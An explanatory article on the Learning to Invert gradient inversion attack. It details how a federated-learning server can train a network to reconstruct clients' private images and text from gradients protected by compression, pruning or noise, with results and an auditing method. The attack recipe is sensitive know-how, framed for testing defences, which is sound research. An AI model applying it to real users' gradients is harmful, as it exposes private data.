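# Learning to Invert: Recovering Private Data from Defended Gradients in Federated Learning

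## What federated learning shares and how gradients leak data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. The clients never upload their photographs or patient records to the central server that runs the training. They send it numbers computed from those data, usually gradients, which the server uses to improve the shared model. Since 2019, researchers have shown that anyone who holds a gradient can often reconstruct the training examples used to compute it. This is called gradient inversion.

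Learning to Invert (LTI) is a gradient inversion attack on systems that already have a defence in place. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Learning To Invert* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Ruihan Wu and Xiangyu Chen, who contributed equally, and Kilian Weinberger were at Cornell University, and Chuan Guo was at Meta AI. Weinberger had co-advised Guo's PhD at Cornell. Guo has since moved, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, March 2026), a paper on how language models handle conflicting instructions, lists OpenAI as the affiliation.

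### One round of training

A round starts when the server sends its current model to the clients. The model has adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a loss measures how wrong its answers are. Each client runs the model on some of its own examples and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. The client sends the gradient to the server, which averages the gradients from all the clients and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The next round starts with the updated model.

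That is federated SGD, the simplest version of federated learning and the one LTI attacks. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) explains that in federated averaging, each client takes several training steps locally and sends back the resulting parameters. Deployments may also train with optimizers such as Adam, which blend the current gradient with earlier ones, so the server receives a blended update and never the raw gradient. *Gradient Inversion Attacks Beyond SGD* (ICML 2026) addresses that case, where the usual attacks work less well. Anyone auditing a federated system therefore has to find out what the clients transmit before applying a result about gradients to it.

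The argument that this protects privacy was mostly informal. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, cite an earlier claim that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates enhances privacy. The idea was that an update holds less information than the data, and that nobody can recover the original examples once their updates are added together. Federated learning also had a legal attraction, because keeping data in place fits better with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, as Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

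*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019), which made the attack practical, reports that people had long believed gradients were safe to share. In the paper's meta-review (NeurIPS, 2019), the reviewer noted that federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee, but that companies might be using it as if it did. The reviewer also doubted that the attack would work on gradients from batches of examples. That doubt was reasonable, and batch size still matters a great deal.

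### Reading an input off a gradient

In their tests, Wu and colleagues use a version of LeNet, a small image classifier, that has about 15,000 parameters. A picture from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The gradient has one number for each parameter, so a picture's gradient is about five times as long as the picture itself. That is large enough to hold the picture, though length alone doesn't prove that the picture can be recovered.

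In one case recovery takes a single division. Consider a neuron in a linear (or fully connected) layer. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a further parameter, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Write L for the loss and δ for ∂L/∂z, the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. Raising the weight wₖ slightly changes z by xₖ times that amount, so by the chain rule

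∂L/∂wₖ = δ · xₖ

Raising the bias changes z one for one, so

∂L/∂b = δ

Divide the first by the second and δ cancels, leaving xₖ, the private input.

Suppose the input is three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and δ is −0.4. The client sends weight gradients of −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 and a bias gradient of −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back exactly 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The server can do this without knowing the label or running a search. The division fails only when δ is zero, for instance when the neuron has a ReLU activation (which outputs zero for any negative value) and this input gives it a negative value. Geiping and colleagues proved that the input to a stack of fully connected layers can be recovered in the same way if each layer has a bias and at least one non-zero derivative.

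When the batch contains more than one example, the server receives gradients that combine them, and the division returns a weighted mixture of the inputs. Each input's weight is its own δ divided by the sum of all the δs. Two pictures with equal δ come out as an even blend, like a double exposure. Diana and colleagues use this mixture as the starting point for a family of attacks that try to separate the inputs.

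The other obstacle is that image classifiers usually begin with convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, and have the fully connected layer at the end. Division at that layer recovers its input, which is an internal summary of the picture rather than the pixels, and usually the class label as well.

### Matching gradients

For those networks Zhu and colleagues turned inversion into a search. The server knows the model, so it can compute the gradient of any example it cares to make up. It starts with random noise as a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′, computes their gradient ∇W′, and compares this with the gradient ∇W that the client sent. Then it adjusts the dummy data to shrink the difference, and repeats:

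minimize over x′ and y′: ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

For a batch of B examples, the server makes up B dummy examples and compares the sum of their gradients with the sum for the real batch. This comparison is the gradient-matching objective, and attacks that use it are called optimization-based attacks. The formula does not include the true pictures, so the attacker has to hope that data which produce the same gradient are the same data.

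Zhu and colleagues report reconstructing images from four datasets with a mean squared error (MSE) below 0.03, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while an earlier method's error exceeded 0.2. But the test conditions favored the attacker. The models had random, untrained weights, and because the method needs second derivatives, the researchers replaced the ReLU activations with smooth ones. The method worked on batches of at most eight images, each no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

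Later work relaxed much of this. Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients, using the cosine of the angle between them, and added a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. They recovered recognizable photographs from a trained ResNet-152, a very deep image network, and also recovered a few of the pictures in a batch of 100. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) first searched among the pictures that a pretrained image generator can produce, then fine-tuned the generator to fit the observed gradient. They did this because a gradient often doesn't contain enough information to identify its input. Two different inputs can have the same gradient even when the model is large, so the attacker needs another way to tell a plausible picture from an implausible one.

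Text is harder to recover because words are discrete, so a search can't move between them in small steps. Zhu and colleagues instead searched over embeddings, the continuous vectors that represent words inside a language model, then chose the word whose embedding was closest to each result.

### Three defences

A client can degrade the gradient before sending it, and Wu and colleagues test three ways of doing so. Without any of them, LeNet's gradient takes 480,000 bits at the usual 32 bits per number.

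Sign compression sends only the sign of each gradient coordinate and discards the magnitude, so each parameter takes one bit, or 15,000 bits in all. The client applies the defence to each example's gradient before the gradients are summed. With four examples, the server therefore receives, for each parameter, the sum of four values, each +1 or −1.

Gradient pruning keeps the coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. At a pruning rate of 0.99, about 150 of LeNet's 15,000 values remain. Wu and colleagues' definition of the pruning rate α contradicts itself, which matters for reproducing the result. According to the first half of the definition, the client zeroes the smallest 1 − α of the coordinates, which at 0.99 would remove 1% and leave 14,850. According to the second half, the gradient shrinks to 1 − α times the size of the model, which is 150. Only the second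 reading fits the compression figure. It also matches the convention in Jeon and colleagues, for whom 99% sparsity means that the attacker works from 1% of the gradient.

In Gaussian perturbation, the client leaves the gradient uncompressed and adds independent noise to each of its 15,000 coordinates. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is 0.1 in the image tests. The technique comes from differential privacy, where the noise level formally limits what the release can reveal.

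### Why compression looked like enough

Noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model much less accurate. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.0001 did not stop their attack, and a variance of 0.001 only added blemishes to the recovered images. A variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) did stop it, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, fell from 76.3% to 45.3%.

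Pruning looked far better. Removing up to 10% of the coordinates barely affected the attack, removing 20% left obvious artefacts in the recovered pictures, and removing more made them unrecognizable. Engineers who wanted to save bandwidth had already found that they could drop over 99% of the coordinates, compressing gradients more than 300-fold, without losing accuracy, provided they corrected for the accumulated error. Training therefore seemed to tolerate far more pruning than was needed to stop the attack, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that compression was a practical defence. They had tested pruning only up to 70%, so safety at 99% was a natural but untested extrapolation.

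Wu and colleagues cite Jeon and colleagues among the work in which compression limited attacks, but Jeon and colleagues' 2021 results were mixed. Given only 1% of the gradient, their generator-based attack produced pictures about as good, on average, as those the attack of Geiping and colleagues produced from the whole gradient at a batch size of four. That quality was modest, with a signal-to-noise ratio of around 13.8 decibels, or an MSE of roughly 0.04. Noise at a level of 0.01 did not eliminate the advantage of having a generator. Noise at 0.1 reduced it, and Jeon and colleagues judged that differential privacy remained a valid defence at a conservative setting.

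Huang and colleagues reached the most reassuring conclusion, that defences could hold off the best attacks then available with "minor data utility loss". The attack by Geiping and colleagues relied on knowing the private labels and the batch's internal normalization statistics, neither of which a client has to share, and it was considerably weaker without them. Huang and colleagues gave the attack both when they tested defences against it.

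Pruning alone was a weak defence, since pictures were still recognizable after 90% of the gradient was removed. Huang and colleagues estimated that at least 99.9% had to be pruned for safety, and at that rate accuracy on CIFAR10 dropped from 93.4% to 83.6%. Their favourable verdict is based on combining 90% pruning with InstaHide, a scheme that blends each private image with others and flips the signs of random pixels before training. With batches of 32, this combination made reconstructions almost unrecognizable and reduced accuracy by about seven points.

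### The attacker that Wu and colleagues assume

All of these judgements came from optimization-based attacks. Wu and colleagues argue that testing a defence only against such attacks can give a "false sense of security". When the search fails, the defence may have destroyed the information, or the information may still be there and the search may use it badly. For example, a pruned gradient has zeros where the true gradient mostly does not, so an attacker who tries to match every coordinate is fitting the wrong values. Zhu and colleagues' pruning result fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. LTI is adaptive because it trains a neural network, the inversion model, on gradients that have been through the same defence.

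The attacker is an honest-but-curious server. It follows the protocol and sends out the genuine model, but it studies the gradients it receives. It knows the model's weights, which it needs to run the training, and it knows which defence the clients use and at what setting. It sees the aggregated gradient, which is the sum over the batch after the defence has acted on each example's gradient. Huang and colleagues observe that a server can attack this total even under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual contributions and reveals only their sum.

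Wu and colleagues also assume that the server holds an auxiliary dataset of examples that resemble the private data to some degree. This assumption is the most open to dispute. They defend it by pointing out that Jeon and colleagues also needed data like the victims' to train their image generator, and they allow the auxiliary set to contain some data of a different kind. The difficulty of meeting this assumption varies between systems, since everyday photographs are easier to collect than scans of a rare disease.

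A malicious server would also send clients a model altered to expose their data. Diana and colleagues used this method to recover batches of up to 4,096 examples perfectly.

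## How to train a model that inverts gradients

The server knows the global model and the clients' defence, so it can compute as many defended gradients as it likes from pictures it already has. Wu and colleagues use these pairs of gradients and pictures to train a neural network, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the picture from its defended gradient. Almost all the computing happens before the attack, because the trained network reconstructs a client's data in a single pass.

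### The training loop

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of B examples from the auxiliary dataset.
2. Compute each example's gradient on the current global model, using the weights that the server sends to the clients.
3. Apply the clients' defence to each gradient and add up the results.
4. Feed the sum to the inversion model, which outputs B reconstructed examples.
5. Measure the error between the reconstructions and the true examples, and adjust the inversion model to reduce it.

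The global model's weights stay fixed throughout. When a real gradient arrives from the clients, the server only has to do step 4.

In symbols, f_w is the global model with weights w, ℓ is its loss, D is the defence and g_θ is the inversion model with its own weights θ. For a batch S of examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_B, y_B), step 3 produces

G = Σᵢ D[∇_w ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)]

and the training objective is

minimize over θ: the average of ℓ_attack(g_θ(G), S) over batches S from the auxiliary dataset

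LTI directly minimizes the error in the reconstructed image, which is what the attacker cares about, whereas an optimization-based attack compares gradients. But LTI can only do this on the auxiliary data, so the attack depends on the trained model generalizing to the private data.

### Scoring a batch that has no order

A sum is the same whichever way round its terms are. If a batch contains a cat and a truck, the server receives the cat's gradient plus the truck's, and nothing in that total indicates which picture came first. An inversion model that reconstructs both perfectly but lists the truck first has done its job, and the loss shouldn't penalize it. Wu and colleagues therefore try every way of pairing outputs with true examples and keep the cheapest:

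ℓ_attack = min over π of Σᵢ ℓ_single(g_θ(G)ᵢ, (x_π(i), y_π(i)))

Here π is a permutation, meaning one way of reordering the batch, and ℓ_single is the error for one pair. Suppose the first output has an error of 0.30 against the cat and 0.02 against the truck, and the second has 0.03 against the cat and 0.25 against the truck. Pairing them in the listed order costs 0.55 and swapping them costs 0.05, so the loss is 0.05. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out g_θ and so compares pieces of the gradient with the examples. This is evidently a slip.)

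A batch of four has 24 possible pairings, few enough to try them all. For larger batches, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows with the cube of the batch size.

Wu and colleagues take this loss from *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019), which also describes a problem that the loss doesn't solve. An ordinary network has numbered outputs, and each item has to be assigned to one of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that names the colours of two objects. For blue and red, output 1 might give blue and output 2 red. For blue and green, output 1 gives blue again and output 2 gives green. For red and green, both colours were previously assigned to output 2, so output 1 has to switch abruptly to one of them. Networks are bad at learning such jumps. LTI's inversion model also has numbered outputs, which may partly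 explain why larger batches are harder for it. Wu and colleagues tested at most four images or one text per batch, and they suggest that bigger batches may need a better architecture and loss.

### What changes when the defence changes

When the defence changes, LTI needs a different function D in step 3. For example, if the clients switch from sign compression to pruning, the server prunes its own training gradients and trains again. The objective and the network stay the same, though for text Wu and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate (the size of each training step) for each defence.

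Optimization-based attacks need more thought. The two that Wu and colleagues ran on images compare the direction of the dummy gradient with that of the observed one. Under sign compression the observed vector contains only +1s and −1s, and no real gradient looks like that, so a perfect dummy picture would still be a poor match. For a single example, Wu and colleagues replaced the comparison with a penalty on every coordinate where the dummy gradient has the wrong sign:

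penalty for coordinate i = max(−(dummy gradient)ᵢ · (observed sign)ᵢ, 0)

The attack then minimizes the sum of the squared penalties. With four examples this no longer works, because the server doesn't know the signs of any one example's gradient. The attack would have to average the signs of the individual dummy gradients, but the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so it gives the search no direction to move in. Learning to Invert replaces it with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. For pruned gradients, the attack compares only the coordinates that survived.

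Each of these choices is reasonable, but each could go wrong. For example, the sign penalty is correctly zero when every sign matches, but it is also zero when the dummy gradient is zero. So a search can lower the penalty by finding a picture that the global model already classifies with great confidence, whether or not that picture resembles the private one. If an attack with a hand-made objective fails, the objective may be the reason.

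LTI also uses no hand-written rule about what pictures look like, such as the smoothness penalty in the attack by Geiping and colleagues. The inversion model learns what pictures look like from the auxiliary data.

### The networks and what they cost to train

The inversion model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. For images, Wu and colleagues used three layers with a hidden size of 3,000 or 10,000, depending on memory. The model takes the gradient as one long list and outputs 3,072 pixel values for each picture in the batch. With LeNet's 15,000 gradient coordinates as input and 3,000 hidden units, the first layer alone has 45 million weights, 3,000 times as many as LeNet itself.

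For a single image, the network learns to minimise the mean squared error, so its best output is the average of all the images that could have produced the gradient it received. Reconstructions therefore tend to be blurred when a defence has destroyed detail.

For text, the MLP has hidden layers of 600 and 1,000 units. At each position in the sentence, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the true token gets a high probability. If the gradient doesn't determine the word, a common word is the safest guess. Wu and colleagues observe that most of LTI's mistakes are frequent words such as "the". For example, LTI reconstructed "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley" as "the weights leaked the the the over the pull below".

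| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Global models attacked | LeNet, ResNet20 | BERT, three-layer transformer |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 200 | 100 |
| Training batch size | 256 | 64 |
| Time per run | about 1.5 hours | about 3 hours |
| Graphics card | RTX 2080 | RTX 3090 |

These are consumer cards, so almost anyone could run the attack. But every combination of global model, batch size and defence needs its own training run, and the times can't apply to all of them. In the commands Wu and colleagues published with their code, attacking ResNet20 with one image takes 40 epochs, while attacking LeNet with batches of four takes 5,000 epochs and the larger hidden size. An auditor should allow well over 1.5 hours for that LeNet attack.

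### Feature hashing for large models

A fully connected first layer needs one weight for every pair of input coordinate and hidden unit. Wu and colleagues attack BERT, a language model, while it learns to classify sentences. In their set-up, BERT has about 86 million trainable parameters, and its gradient has one coordinate for each. With 600 hidden units, the first layer would need about 52 billion weights. At 32 bits each, they would take up about 200 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 3090.

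Wu and colleagues shrink the gradient first, by feature hashing. They assign each coordinate at random to one of k bins and add up the values in each bin. Take a gradient with six coordinates and three bins:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bin | B | A | B | C | A | B |

Bin A holds −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, bin B holds 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8, and bin C holds 0.4. The inversion model receives (−0.5, 0.8, 0.4) instead of the six values. The assignment is random but fixed, so coordinate 5 goes to bin A in every training gradient and in the real one. The model can therefore learn what a large value in bin A tends to mean.

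Hashing BERT's gradient to 1% of its length leaves 860,000 bins, which shrinks the inversion model's first layer to about 0.5 billion weights, or 2 gigabytes. Wu and colleagues hashed the smaller transformer's gradient (1.1 million trainable parameters) to 10% of its length and ResNet20's (270,000) to 50%, while LeNet's needed no hashing.

Binning loses information, because 0.3 and −0.3 in the same bin give the same result as two zeros. A pruned gradient loses less because most of its values are zero. At a pruning rate of 0.99, BERT's gradient has about 860,000 nonzero values for its 860,000 bins, or one per bin on average.

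LTI uses a cruder version of the hashing method that Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) developed for spam filtering in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*. Their version also gives each coordinate a random sign, + or −, before adding it to its bin. The inner product of two hashed vectors includes unwanted products between different coordinates that share a bin, and the random signs make these average out to zero. Weinberger and colleagues used this to prove that hashing preserves inner products on average, but their proof doesn't cover LTI's plain sums. The missing signs probably matter less for gradients than for word counts, since gradient values are already both positive and negative, but Wu and colleagues don't test this.

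### How much auxiliary data, and how similar

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of gradient inversion, calls the need for an auxiliary dataset a significant limitation of attacks like LTI. In LTI's main image experiments, Wu and colleagues give the attacker CIFAR10's 50,000 training images and treat its 10,000 test images as the clients' private data. The two sets share no images, but they are very similar and cover the same ten classes, which makes the attack easier.

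Learning to Invert then tested LTI under harder conditions, always with LeNet and one image at a time. The first test cut the auxiliary set in steps from 50,000 images to 500. The error rose as the set shrank, but 5,000 images did nearly as well as 50,000. Even with 500, LTI beat the rival attacks wherever a defence was in place. An auditor with a larger model or bigger batches may need more than 5,000 images, so it is safer to keep adding data until the error stops falling.

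Learning to Invert also varied the mix of classes in the attacker's training set. It split CIFAR10 into two groups of five classes, trained the global model on the first group only, and gave the attacker both groups in different proportions. When only 1% of the attacker's images (250) came from the first group, LTI still reached an MSE of 0.02 or less under sign compression, but it failed badly when none did.

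It is odd that 250 images make so much difference, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the global model had not been trained on the other five classes. It would make large errors on those images, and their gradients would look quite unlike the gradients of images from familiar classes. An inversion model trained only on gradients from the familiar classes would not have learned to invert the others.

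Wu and colleagues found a partial fix that needs no pictures from the right classes. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents a picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. They applied the DCT to the wrong-class pictures, computed the mean and variance of the resulting values, drew new values from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and converted these back into images. The synthetic images show no objects, but they have about the right balance of coarse and fine structure. The attacker trains on them together with the wrong-class pictures.

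| Defence | MSE with CIFAR10 training images | MSE with wrong classes plus synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Sign compression | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| Pruning, 0.99 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.029 |

A blank rectangle in CIFAR10's average colour would have an MSE of about 0.06, which is the variance of the pixel values. The repaired attack does far better than that with no defence, but not much better under pruning. There it also does slightly worse than GI-GIP, the generator-based attack of Jeon and colleagues (0.045 against 0.043), although according to the caption to these results it beats GI-GIP under every defence. GI-GIP did have the advantage of a generator trained on the right kind of picture.

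When Wu and colleagues skipped the DCT step and fitted the Gaussian to the raw pixels, the error without a defence rose from 0.015 to 0.045. They suspect that the DCT version works better because it keeps the frequencies typical of real images.

### Training on nonsense sentences

For text, the attacker can do without real sentences altogether. Wu and colleagues assumed that it knows only how common each word is, and built pseudo-sentences by drawing the word at each position independently. The results have no grammar and no meaning. They compared these with real auxiliary text on two tasks. In one, BERT learns to classify sentences from CoLA, a collection labelled for grammatical acceptability, and the attacker has 8,551 real sentences. In the other, the small transformer learns to predict the next word in WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the attacker has about 180,000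 real passages of 16 tokens. The figures are the percentage of tokens that LTI recovered in the right position:

| Defence | CoLA, real text | CoLA, pseudo-sentences | WikiText, real text | WikiText, pseudo-sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 52.0 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Sign compression | 63.9 | 50.8 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| Pruning, 0.99 | 58.9 | 38.7 | 70.8 | 86.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 54.0 | 38.0 | 82.5 | 90.3 |

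On CoLA the nonsense costs between 10 and 20 points. On WikiText it beats real text every time, by as much as 17 points.

Wu and colleagues don't explain the WikiText result, but they note that a model that predicts the next word uses the text itself as its labels, and that earlier work had shown labels are easy to recover from gradients. So the WikiText gradient probably contains a lot of direct information about each word. Training on real text could then even hurt, because an inversion model can lower its training error by learning which words usually follow which, and then rely on those patterns instead of the gradient. Pseudo-sentences have no such patterns to learn. CoLA has only one label per sentence, so the gradient contains less information about each word, and knowing which words tend to occur together in English is more useful.

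The operator of a next-word model can't dismiss the attack by arguing that nobody else has text like its users' text, because an attacker may need only a table of word frequencies. No such result exists for images, where the attacker still needed pictures of some kind and did much better with ones similar to the users' own.

### Tailored inversion models and stale weights

An MLP takes the gradient as one flat list and has to learn which coordinates belong to the same layer of the global model. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) builds this information into the attack model, which is also trained in advance, by using a theoretical analysis to base its architecture on the global model's structure. This makes the method somewhat less convenient than LTI, because attacking a different global model requires changing the attack model's architecture, not just its input size.

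An inversion model trained in advance learns from gradients computed at one setting of the global model's weights. Further rounds of training change those weights, so the same image produces a different kind of gradient, which the inversion model was not trained on.

This makes a whole training run harder to follow, because the attacker has to retrain the inversion model regularly or accept worse pictures. But it does little to protect any single round. The server chose that round's weights, so it can store them with the gradient it received and train an inversion model for exactly those weights later.

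## How to test a defence with the attack, and what the tests found

An auditor can only score a reconstruction against the original, so the test needs stand-in private data that the inversion model never saw in training. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 random images from CIFAR10's test set. They computed gradients from them, applied a defence, ran the attack and measured how far each reconstruction was from the original. They tested LeNet and ResNet20, a deeper image classifier, with batches of one and four images. The text tests used one sentence or passage at a time, with BERT on CoLA and the small transformer on WikiText.

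Every test uses the same sign compression and 99% pruning, but the level of Gaussian noise varies. In the commands that Wu and colleagues published, σ is 0.1 for images, 0.01 for WikiText and 0.001 for CoLA, so the noise variance is 10,000 times smaller for CoLA than for images. Gradient sizes also differ between models, so a claim that LTI beats Gaussian noise means little without σ and the model.

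### The rival attacks

The image tests compare LTI with two earlier optimization-based attacks. IG ("Inverting Gradients"), by Geiping and colleagues, matches the direction of the gradient and favours smooth images. GI-GIP, by Jeon and colleagues, searches the outputs of an image generator.

The rival on text is TAG, which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, designed for transformers. It searches over word embeddings, as Zhu and colleagues did, but with a different measure of distance between the dummy gradient ∇W′ and the observed gradient ∇W:

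‖∇W′ − ∇W‖₂ + α · ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖₁

The first term is the Euclidean distance and the second is the sum of the absolute differences. In a pretrained language model, most gradient coordinates are close to zero and a few are large. The large ones dominate the Euclidean distance, so Deng and colleagues added the second term to give the small ones more weight. The factor α is larger for layers near the input.

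Wu and colleagues adapted TAG in the same way as the image attacks. They used the sign penalty for compressed gradients and compared the surviving coordinates for pruned ones. They list no change to any competing attack for Gaussian noise.

### Scoring a picture

The main measure is MSE. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is better. For pixels between 0 and 1,

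PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Wu and colleagues report a PSNR of 20.2 decibels for the test in which LTI's MSE is 0.012, although that MSE converts to 19.2 decibels. The figures can differ because averaging PSNR over many images is not the same as converting the average MSE. For example, two images with errors of 0.002 and 0.022 have an average MSE of 0.012, but their PSNRs are 27.0 and 16.6, which average 21.8. The average PSNR can be higher than the converted MSE, but never lower. A big gap means that the attack did very well on some images and badly on others.

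The other two measures are meant to better reflect what a person would notice. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a trained image network and measures the distance between the internal features it produces for each, so a lower score means a closer match. These measures are a useful check because LTI trains on MSE, which gives it an advantage when MSE is also the score.

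### What an attacker scores without the gradient

These numbers are hard to interpret without the score of a blind guess. Under MSE, a blank rectangle in the average colour is close to the best blind guess, and its error is roughly the variance of the pixel values, about 0.06. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives the standard deviations of CIFAR10's three colour channels as 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616. Squaring and averaging them gives an MSE of 0.063, or a PSNR of 12.0 decibels. Those figures are for the training images, but the test images have almost the same spread. notebook.community's *CIFAR 10 statistics* gives their overall standard deviation as 64.06 on a scale of 0 to 255, which also works out to an MSE of 0.063.

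An attack can easily do worse than this. Two unrelated pictures differ, on average, by twice the variance, so an attacker who returned a random CIFAR10 photograph for every gradient would score about 0.126. That is a larger error than a grey rectangle would get, even though the photograph is sharp.

Some code for CIFAR10 uses smaller standard deviations. A Hugging Face discussion titled *normalization* lists them as 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.201, and one participant calls them wrong. According to a comment reproduced by Lightrun, they are averages of the deviations within each image. Squaring them therefore gives a different baseline, a minimum error of about 0.04 for an attacker who learned only each image's average colour.

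### Results on images

These are the MSEs for LeNet with one image, with the blank picture added for comparison:

| Attack | No defence | Sign compression | Pruning, 0.99 | Noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| GI-GIP | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| LTI | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Blank picture | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

GI-GIP is the best attack on an undefended gradient, but LTI is the best when any defence is in place, by a wide margin against sign compression and noise. LTI's error is 78% lower than the blank picture's under sign compression and 81% lower under noise. The noise result most undermines earlier advice, because the attack by Zhu and colleagues had failed at this noise level. Under the same noise, GI-GIP's error is about the same as a random photograph's.

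Against pruning, LTI's error is just under half that of a blank picture. Its lead over GI-GIP is smaller here and nearly disappears in the perceptual measures. Wu and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.472 for LTI and 0.474 for GI-GIP, and an SSIM of 0.378 for LTI and 0.346 for GI-GIP. LeNet's gradient seems to leak something about the picture even after 99% of it is pruned, but the evidence that LTI recovers much more than GI-GIP is weak.

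An average can hide large differences between pictures, as GI-GIP's result under sign compression shows. Its MSE of 0.091 is worse than a blank picture's and converts to a PSNR of 10.4 decibels, but its average PSNR is 13.6. So it must have recovered some pictures much better than others. This fits the four random samples that Wu and colleagues show, where GI-GIP succeeded on one and failed on three. Geiping and colleagues saw similar variation on large photographs: two pictures of fish leaked badly, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing usable. Jeon and colleagues argue that the best reconstruction in a batch is a better guide to the threat than the average. A defence that does well on average can still fully expose one client's photograph, so an auditor should report the worst cases too.

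For the harder settings, the table below gives average PSNR. A blank picture would score at least 12.0.

| Global model and batch size | Attack | No defence | Sign compression | Pruning, 0.99 | Noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, B = 4 | IG | 10.1 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| | GI-GIP | 23.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| | LTI | 19.5 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| ResNet20, B = 1 | IG | 9.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
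| | GI-GIP | 12.6 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| | LTI | 18.0 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| ResNet20, B = 4 | IG | 9.2 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| | GI-GIP | 11.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| | LTI | 12.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.6 |

With a defence in place, neither rival attack reaches 12 decibels anywhere in this table. Beating the best previous attack is therefore often easy, and comparing LTI with a blank picture is more informative. LTI comfortably beats the blank picture for LeNet with four images and for ResNet20 with one.

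For ResNet20 with four images, however, Wu and colleagues report an MSE of 0.035 to 0.039 for LTI. That is about 40% better than a blank grey picture, but barely better than the 0.04 that comes from knowing only each picture's average colour. The reported PSNRs, 12.3 to 12.6 decibels, imply even worse reconstructions and are inconsistent with these MSEs. An MSE of 0.039 converts to 14.1 decibels, and the average PSNR can't be lower than that. The reported PSNRs would require an MSE of at least 0.055. Either one set of figures contains a mistake or the two were computed differently. If the PSNRs are right, LTI does hardly better than a blank grey picture in this setting, whichever defence the clients use.

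It is also unclear how well the rival attacks ran on ResNet20. IG scores only 9.3 decibels there with no defence, while Geiping and colleagues, in their own tests on a variant of ResNet20, got 14.0 with trained weights and 19.8 with untrained ones. On LeNet, IG scored higher in the LTI tests (22.3) than in the original ones (about 18). The networks aren't identical, so these differences don't show that anyone ran IG badly. But an auditor who wants to use IG as evidence should first reproduce a published result with it.

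### A control that never sees the gradient

The blank picture is easy to calculate for MSE but harder for SSIM or LPIPS, and in a real audit the data won't be CIFAR10. It is safer to measure the baseline by training the same inversion model on the same auxiliary pictures, but with the gradients shuffled so that each picture comes with some other picture's gradient. The model can then learn only what pictures look like in general. The auditor tests it with shuffled gradients as well, and scores it with every measure used for the real attack. The gap between its scores and the real attack's scores is what the attacker gained from the gradient.

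This takes one extra training run for each setting, and it would settle the question about ResNet20 with four images. A second control could receive only the label. Labels are easy to read from gradients, and someone who knows that a picture shows a ship can guess that much of it is blue. If LTI does no better than that control, it has recovered only the kind of picture from the gradient.

### Results on text

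On CoLA, LTI recovers 54 to 64% of tokens in the right position, depending on the defence, and TAG recovers 2 to 8%. Two features of the scoring make that gap hard to interpret.

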